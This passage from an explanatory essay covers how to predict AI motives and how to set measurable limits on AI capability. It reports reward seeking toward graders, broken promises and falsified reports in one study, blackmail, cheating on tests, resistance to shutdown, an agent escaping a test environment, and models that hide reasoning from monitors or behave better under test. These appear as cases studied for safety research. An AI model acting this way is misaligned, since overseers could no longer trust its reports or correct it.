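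Skill can be hard to know too. A rating summarises results against past opponents. Anyone who knew KataGo's rating would have expected it to beat an amateur, but amateurs learned to win by surrounding its ring of stones. Even perfect knowledge of two players' goals and ratings wouldn't show who will win if the ratings are equal, because the formula then gives each player an expected score of 0.5. The method also doesn't help predict events that no agent can control, such as next month's weather.

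A correct prediction of the outcome may also leave out what people care about most. A passenger will reach the airport whether the friend at the wheel drives carefully or runs several red lights. If an AI reliably makes money for its owner, we can predict that it will make money again, but not whether it will break the law to do so.

People can sometimes predict the means an agent will use without knowing its goal. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry electrical power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. Energy and raw materials are useful for many goals, so an observer might expect a capable agent to acquire them whatever its final aim. This kind of prediction is weaker, because it assumes that the system has a lasting aim.

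Unpredictable behaviour doesn't prove superior skill. According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a system that is less capable than people overall may still surprise us because it searches among possibilities that people handle badly. Krenn's detector program produced designs that no physicist had foreseen, but it could only design detectors.

### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what something will do, which he called stances. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the thing's physical state and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will work as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock, without knowing whether it contains a spring or a chip. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation,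 and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants given those beliefs. One of his examples was a chess computer, whose moves could be too complicated for even its designers to predict in the other two ways.

In a 1981 essay, Dennett imagined a contest between a person and a Martian who predicts everything from physics alone. They watch a woman answer the telephone. She repeats her husband's news that he is coming home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up some wine. The person predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating the movements of an enormous number of particles, and finds the person's success almost miraculous. Like Yudkowsky's passenger, the person does not know which streets the car will take.

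The physical stance still works in principle for an unfamiliar mind, since every AI obeys the laws of physics. In practice, applying it to a language model means running the model, which shows only what it does with one input. The design stance is less useful here because nobody designed the network's internal steps. Researchers have worked out only some of these steps, such as the two calculations Claude uses to add 36 and 59.

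The intentional stance works best for predicting a mind unlike ours, because it doesn't depend on how the mind works inside. It worked for Deep Blue, which chose its moves very differently from Kasparov. But an observer has to supply the beliefs and desires, and people usually borrow their own. A passenger in a friend's car, for example, assumes the friend would rather not crash. This habit is unreliable with an unfamiliar mind, and observing the mind's behaviour may not correct it. A long record of lost games could come from a bad player who wants to win or a good one who wants to lose. Observers therefore need to know something about how the system's motives formed, as well as how it behaves.

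### Would training produce strange motives?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give AIs motives very unlike ours. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out their argument in steps. In their view, present methods would leave an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce high scores in training. The world such an AI most wanted would be worthless by human standards. A superintelligence could take over and create that world, so people would lose everything they value.

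Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had surviving children, but it would have been hard to predict from this that humans would enjoy ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's eventual preferences will likewise be "practically impossible to predict".

It may seem odd to combine unpredictable motives with such a confident prediction of disaster. But Yudkowsky and Soares are predicting means without ends, as the finders of the alien machine did. They argue that an AI with many preferences would probably have at least one that it could always satisfy a little better with more matter and energy. Suppose it had 50 independent preferences, each with a 5% chance of being open-ended in this way. The chance of at least one open-ended preference would be

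1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

These numbers are invented, and Carlsmith questions the assumptions behind this kind of reasoning. An AI might have one strange goal instead of 50, in which case the chance would be only 5%. An AI with an open-ended preference might also not act on it because it was more averse to the actions required or to the risk of failure. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume an AI so dominant that taking over has almost no downside for it, which is a poor assumption for AIs of intermediate ability.

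### Can anyone test the theory?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that this theory makes no testable predictions about existing AIs. They founded Mechanize, which works on automating jobs, so they have a stake in the dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares cite existing AIs, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, another that cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are distinctly human. They add that millions of people use these systems every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone.

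Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers train chatbots to sound friendly, so friendly words are little evidence of what is going on inside them. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in cookies plans to poison everyone. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we know from long experience why people bake cookies, and we don't have that kind of experience with AI.

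Barnett and colleagues make a better criticism of the evolution analogy. Evolution could adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every weight in a network. They think training is more like an upbringing, and that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too. Carlsmith adds that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have made them want it. A language model learns early in training what people mean by honesty and helpfulness, which makes those concepts more likely to shape its motives.

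The two sides also disagree about how much people can learn from weaker systems. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages in which, like Microsoft today, it is hard to control but can't take over the world. They think developers could observe and correct problems during these stages, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares think the change that matters is when an AI becomes strong enough to take over, because nobody can safely test how it behaves after that.

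The complaint about testability is partly right. Both sides can explain why today's AIs are mostly pleasant, so pleasant behaviour is weak evidence for either. But the complaint also applies to Barnett and colleagues' view. People have done almost every bad thing that an AI could do, so "human drives" could explain nearly any misconduct. A better test would look for one motive that developers didn't intend, by changing something that only a system with that motive would respond to.

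### How human-like do safe motives have to be?

Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that today's AIs have strange motives, if they have motives at all. But he thinks anyone who treats a chatbot's bad behaviour as a sign that safety is hard should also treat good behaviour as a sign that it is easier. He also doubts that safe motives have to be human-like. An image classifier makes some mistakes that no person would make and can still be reliable enough to use. He thinks differences between an AI's internal processes and ours matter much less than whether its behaviour in practice differs from ours in disastrous ways.

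An AI that people trusted to run the world would need almost exactly the right long-term goals, because it would pursue them to extremes. Carlsmith would rather build AIs that follow instructions and turn down opportunities to seize power. For such an AI, motives about its own actions could be enough, without motives about the future of the world. For example, an agent with a rule against lying refuses to tell a lie now, even if refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. Such a rule could hold in every case that comes up even if the concepts behind it were strange.

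A firm rule would also make an AI easier to predict, because an observer could exclude some of its routes to a goal. But an AI told to make money without breaking the law has a reason to look for harmful actions that the law doesn't quite cover. Carlsmith also concedes that strange motives make it harder for people to foresee how a rule will apply in a new case. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AIs smarter than people.

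### The assistant as a character

On another view, an AI's motives look easier to predict. A model that has learned to continue any text can write in the voice of many kinds of people, and later training selects one of them, a helpful assistant. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested describing chatbots as playing roles. An observer would then predict an assistant's behavior in a new situation by asking what that character would do, much as a reader can guess how someone in a novel will take bad news.

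In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The model then gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code. It wrote, for instance, that AIs should enslave people. This didn't happen when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class. The model seems to have learned what kind of character would write the code, and not just how to write it.

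Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an actress who predicts drunks without getting drunk. Similarly, a system can produce a character's words without sharing the character's motives, which is a reason for caution. This may not matter in ordinary conversation, because a consistent performance is as predictable as sincere behavior. It would matter if the system also had aims that the role usually hid. Reinforcement learning could well produce such aims, since it strengthens whatever scores well, whether or not a helpful character would do it.

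### Pleasing the grader

The program that scores a model's answers in reinforcement learning is called a grader. A model that tries to do what its developers intend and a model that tries to please the grader will behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. (A model "believes" something here if it answers and acts as though it were true.)

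Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI used a language model to write thousands of fake articles, memos and textbooks. In one set, OpenAI's grader favoured one style of Python code and OpenAI's leaders favoured the opposite. In another set, the researchers swapped these preferences. They trained one copy of a model on each set and then compared the copies' code. The larger the difference in the grader's favour, the more the model was trying to please the grader.

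Both details of the design matter. If the documents had described only the grader's preferences, a model might have followed them because it believed users shared them. If the researchers had put the grader's preferences in the prompt, the model might have suspected a test. Putting them in the prompt sometimes works anyway. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, a model asked for a random odd number noticed a stray line about a grader that rewarded even ones, and answered 4.

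Højmark and colleagues tested four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had not included safety training. On average across 14 coding tasks, the later stages sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. Their choices between parties other than the grader changed much less.

Another experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only with that tool. OpenAI's leaders always wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, in about 300 attempts for each figure:

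| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

At the early stage, believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise. At the late stage it multiplied them by

(0.87/0.13) / (0.09/0.91) ≈ 68

The same pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports for a regulator.

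The researchers also checked their method on models with known habits. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that cheated on coding tests. On one coding task, the average difference in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the cheating one. The method worked less well on a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

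The evidence for the trend comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and two of the four main coding tests gave mixed results. Released models also go through safety training, which these stages did not include. Højmark and colleagues suspect that such training may only teach a model of this kind what graders reward, without changing its goals.

The result supports Yudkowsky and Soares on one point, because training produced a motive that the developers didn't intend and could easily have missed if they had only watched the model under a good grader. It also counts against the character view, since an honest assistant would keep its promise whatever the grader rewarded. But the motive was possible to predict. Several researchers had expected reinforcement learning to produce it, and teachers often meet students who care more about the exam than the subject. Barnett and colleagues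 had named reward hacking, or cheating for a high score, among the most plausible risks. The result fits their picture of familiar faults better than it fits a picture of many alien drives, though it is less reassuring than they suggest.

Knowing that a model wants to please its grader helps people predict its behavior only when it thinks there is a grader, because the motive doesn't determine what it will do otherwise. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that some similar motives are at least as plausible and carry different risks. For example, a model might care only about its score on the current task, or it might want developers to keep it in use. Either motive would lead it to please the grader during training, but the second also gives it a reason to plan beyond the task.

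### Wrong about the goal or wrong about the skill

People who judge an unfamiliar mind by how closely it resembles their own may mistake its goal by reading human motives into it. They may also underestimate its skill because it doesn't use the human method. Either mistake makes their predictions of the outcome unreliable.

Vinge wrote that a superhuman machine would no more be our tool than people are the tools of rabbits. People do refuse to be tools, but they descend from animals that had to survive to reproduce. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, points out that AI systems have no such ancestry, so they could resemble animals but don't have to. He adds that even the idea of a rational agent began as an idealised model of people. The intentional stance could therefore mislead people about a system that may have no lasting desires.

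Drexler's point has limits, because language models learn from text written by people who want to survive. Carlsmith lists resistance to shutdown among the misbehaviour researchers have already seen in AIs, though he thinks a model may resist just to finish its task. In that case, an observer who assumed the model feared death would wrongly predict that it would still resist after finishing.

The opposite mistake has a long history in chess. A reader of the blog Second Thoughts, who had followed computer chess since the early 1980s, recalls how people explained away each advance. When programs played as well as an average club player, people said, fairly, that such players mostly just calculate. When programs began to find moves that a master would have called creative, people put them down to luck. This is one person's memory, but similar reasoning appears in the argument that an AI can't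 discover a theory of gravity because it can't imagine falling as Einstein did. In chess, a blind test would prevent the mistake, because masters who rate each move before they learn who played it can't mark it down for coming from a computer.

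## What should rules and oversight measure?

Governments and AI companies need something that an official or auditor can measure now, because they can't put off every rule until someone can reliably predict an unfamiliar mind. Most of them compare AI with people, which is easy to explain but hard to apply to systems whose abilities are so uneven.

### A ban on matching people

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sanders's office, the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator sets safety rules. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would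 pause AI and jail violators*.

The office's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

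The first definition sets a low bar because a system only has to match people, whereas the word usually means greatly exceeding the best of them. It also doesn't specify which people. Suppose a regulator tests a model on 100 kinds of work, and it matches the average adult at 90 of them, the average professional in each field at 60 and the best specialist at 15. The model is almost certainly illegal if the standard is the average adult, and probably legal if it is the best specialist. Reason magazine objected in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI, which is probably true if "human" means the average adult.

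The clause about easy modification makes sense, because GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score on ARC-AGI-3 when OpenAI changed two settings. But under that clause, a company could break the law with a model whose full abilities nobody had discovered.

The second definition doesn't require a system to resemble people. It would cover one that was brilliant at hacking and persuasion but hopeless at physics. But it is hard to test for. A laboratory can check whether a model can break into a simulated network, but nobody can run a full trial of overthrowing a government, so a regulator would have to judge from tests of parts of the task.

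The bill also bans systems with certain "precursor" traits. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* quotes one of the sponsors' examples, "subverting shutdown commands". This behavior is more concrete than a comparison with human intelligence, and a tester can look for it in any kind of mind. But it matters whether the law means the ability to do this or a tendency to do it, because an ordinary AI agent with permission to manage the programs on a server may well be able to stop the program that would shut it down, even if it never does.

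### Twenty-seven hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a more precise way of using people as the unit. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. The chance of success falls as tasks get longer, roughly as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

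where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and β sets how sharply success falls. Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 1. The model then completes 12-hour tasks 50% of the time, three-hour tasks 80% of the time and 48-hour tasks 20% of the time. The horizon is not how long the model itself works, which may be much less.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. They add that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

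One reason is that human time is expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours means paying for 3,200 hours of expert work. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Another is that when a model completes nearly every task in the set, the results give little evidence of how much more it could do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR put at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

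The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's results to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, so whether a law with a 30-hour threshold applied would depend heavily on which testers METR had hired.

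Human time is also an imperfect measure of how difficult a task is for an AI. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes a person many minutes and a computer no noticeable time. Even for software tasks, difficulty doesn't rise steadily with human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the systems. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way degrees Celsius do for temperature, so a chart can't show how large an improvement is.

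METR has also begun to include open-ended work. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Epoch AI likewise found that AI's abilities had recently improved faster mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

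*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those in Google's. This is a stronger criticism of the projections than of METR's own tests, since METR never claimed that they covered ordinary office work. But a legislator would be badly wrong to treat a 27-hour horizon as permission to leave an AI alone with any three-day job.

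### Guessing the next token

Perplexity is a yardstick with no human reference. It measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen, before reinforcement learning or any other later training. Suppose a model gave the next three tokens of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Together that makes

1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64

and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. If a better model gives each of the three tokens a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is the cube root of 8, or 2. A perfect score would be 1, but no model can reach it on real text, because writers could usually have chosen other words.

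Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. It equals the average training penalty per token, and is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. OpenAI tests its models on some of its own code, which it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and says that models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss had fallen to about 0.76. That is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. The difference compounds with each token, so over 1,000 tokens of code, the later model gives the actual text a probability about 10¹⁰⁰ times higher.

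Pretraining loss has also begun to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's figures that the loss fell at about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen at about 0.156 a year since.

### A limit relative to people

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published these figures on 22 November 2026 with a proposal for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Companies would agree on limits to the loss and other measurements, and wouldn't cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring what their models do.

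Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. They suggest perplexity as the measure and call it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

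*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes an argument for limits that applies even if an AI's aims are exactly right: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Control doesn't always require understanding, since a passenger can tell a driver where to go without knowing the route. But a passenger who understands nothing about roads has no basis for objecting if the driver says the destination is closed.

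The proposed measure doesn't fit the aim very well. Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, but a loss of 0.76 has no human equivalent. They could ask people to predict tokens too, but most would probably do badly, and that would tell us little about whether they can supervise an AI. So the companies would have to decide which loss corresponds to which abilities by watching what models at that level can do, which they could only do after building one.

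Companies could also reach a limit sooner than anyone had planned. Suppose the best model has a loss of 0.90 and the companies agree to stop at 0.80. If the loss fell at its 2022 to 2025 rate, they would have about four and a half years to prepare, but at the rate since early 2026 they would have less than eight months.

Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen if one didn't. Downes (2026), commenting on the post in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment. But a limit constrains a company very little if the company sets it, checks its own compliance and decides when to loosen it.

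### Same loss, different models

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most serious is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. The table combines figures from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit"), The Rupture Brief and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's internal index.

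| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |

OpenAI gave o1 and o3 much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4.5. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could evade the limit. The rule would give them a reason to make their models look bad on a test, when they usually want them to look good. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss got worse while the finished model stayed just as capable. For instance, it might save some of the most useful data for a later stage of training.

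He also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. One risk is that a model learns to produce whatever a faulty grader rewards.

These are good objections to a limit on loss alone, but they are weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which allows for other measurements. Kaplan would add the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring overall ability means relying on benchmarks again, with their problems, and Anthropic's index is as private as OpenAI's code.

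The companies can't yet compare their losses either, because each measures on its own code. The losses also depend on how each model divides text into tokens. If one model treats "Einstein" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, its perplexity per token is 16. If another splits the name into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, the whole name still has a probability of 1/16, but the perplexity per token is 4. Auditors could fix this by testing every model on the same texts and dividing the total loss by the number of characters, if they could keep the texts secret.

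Computing power is another measure that doesn't refer to people, and some laws already use it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. But most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that, and often much less, according to Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve"). These include some of the most capable models in the world. As training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the systems legislators had in mind.

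The speed of AI research may be a better measure, because it bears directly on the danger that people will have less time to notice problems if AI does more of the work of building the next AI. Newsroom America mentions a METR study from November that found AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. The measure isn't simple, though, because a company can only estimate how fast its researchers would have worked without AI.

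### Explaining it on video

Knowing the limits of an AI's ability doesn't help someone decide whether to accept a particular piece of its work. Theoretical computer scientists already face this problem. STOC, one of their leading conferences, adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but each paper needs a video in which an author explains it. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names.

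The video rule relies on the assumption that someone who can explain a result understands it. That was a safe assumption when authors had to find their own proofs. It is less safe now that an AI can also write the explanation, because an author could recite it without understanding it, like the man in Searle's Chinese room. Asking the author questions would be a better test, but viewers can't question a recording. The video may do more good by putting a name and a face to the paper, since most people would rather not have to defend a result they can't explain.

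The rule also works only if an explanation exists and is short enough for a video. For Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a speaker could describe the chain of a million lifts in a few minutes and leave out the rest of the 17 million lines. That would be a reasonable explanation by the standards of most mathematics talks. But if a proof consisted of a billion unrelated cases, an honest author could only say that the computer had checked them all. A strict committee might then reject a proof that a proof checker had accepted.

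People who supervise AI agents have a similar difficulty. They can read a model's written reasoning, or have another program read it, to look for signs of trouble. But Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that this reasoning does not necessarily disclose everything the model does. Altman and Brockman want their first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, so an overseer who relied only on the written reasoning might let a model pass too easily. The reasoning is still worth reading, because on a long task a model probably has to write down much of what it will need later, and it can't easily do that without leaving some trace of its plan.

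### If the AI thinks differently

A limit on ability doesn't require the AI to think as people do. A limit on loss, for example, would apply equally to a model that adds by carrying the 1 and to one that adds by something like turning dials. Limits defined by human ability are a problem because they rely on an AI's abilities going together as people's do. A person who can do a week of skilled programming unaided can nearly always follow simple instructions about page length and deadlines, but research agents have failed to follow such instructions. It would be more dangerous if a model were below the human level on most tasks, and so within the limit, but far above it at breaking into computers. Separate limits for the most dangerous abilities would deal with this better than a single limit on intelligence.

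Tests of behaviour depend, more than they seem to, on the subject being similar to those we already understand. A driving examiner watches a driver for less than an hour and never sees them avoid a child who runs into the road. The examiner can still assume that anyone who drives sensibly past parked cars will try to, because long experience of people supports that assumption. Good results in ordinary situations are weaker evidence when the mind is unfamiliar. The Go program KataGo, for example, beat the best players and then lost to a trick that a beginner could see through. Testers can partly make up for this by searching for situations where a system fails, as KataGo's attackers did, instead of sampling the usual ones. They also have to consider that a capable model may recognise a test and behave better during it.

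People can check some outputs, such as proofs in Lean, without assuming anything about how the AI thinks. Similarly, if an AI designs a railway timetable, a short program can confirm that no two trains are due on the same stretch of track at once. But the check covers only what somebody thought to include. The timetable might still leave a town without a train home in the evening, which a human planner would have avoided without being told. So the check is just as reliable when the AI has unfamiliar habits of mind, but a complete list of requirements becomes more important. Nobody can write such a list for much of what people want from AI, such as good advice or a wise policy.

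Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. Resilience is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital that keeps paper records and practises working without its computers can treat patients during a network failure, whether the cause is a criminal, a flood or an AI with strange motives. Of all the approaches, resilience depends least on what kind of mind an AI has, because nobody has to measure the AI's intelligence or understand its reasoning. It also protects against people who misuse AI.

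It also suits the future that Kapoor and his colleagues expect, in which AI's effects spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Yudkowsky and Soares would say it fails against a superintelligence, because an opponent that plans better than the defenders will look for whatever they forgot to protect, and some losses are too great to recover from. They may be right about that case. But the hospital's paper records cost little and will be useful however capable AI becomes.
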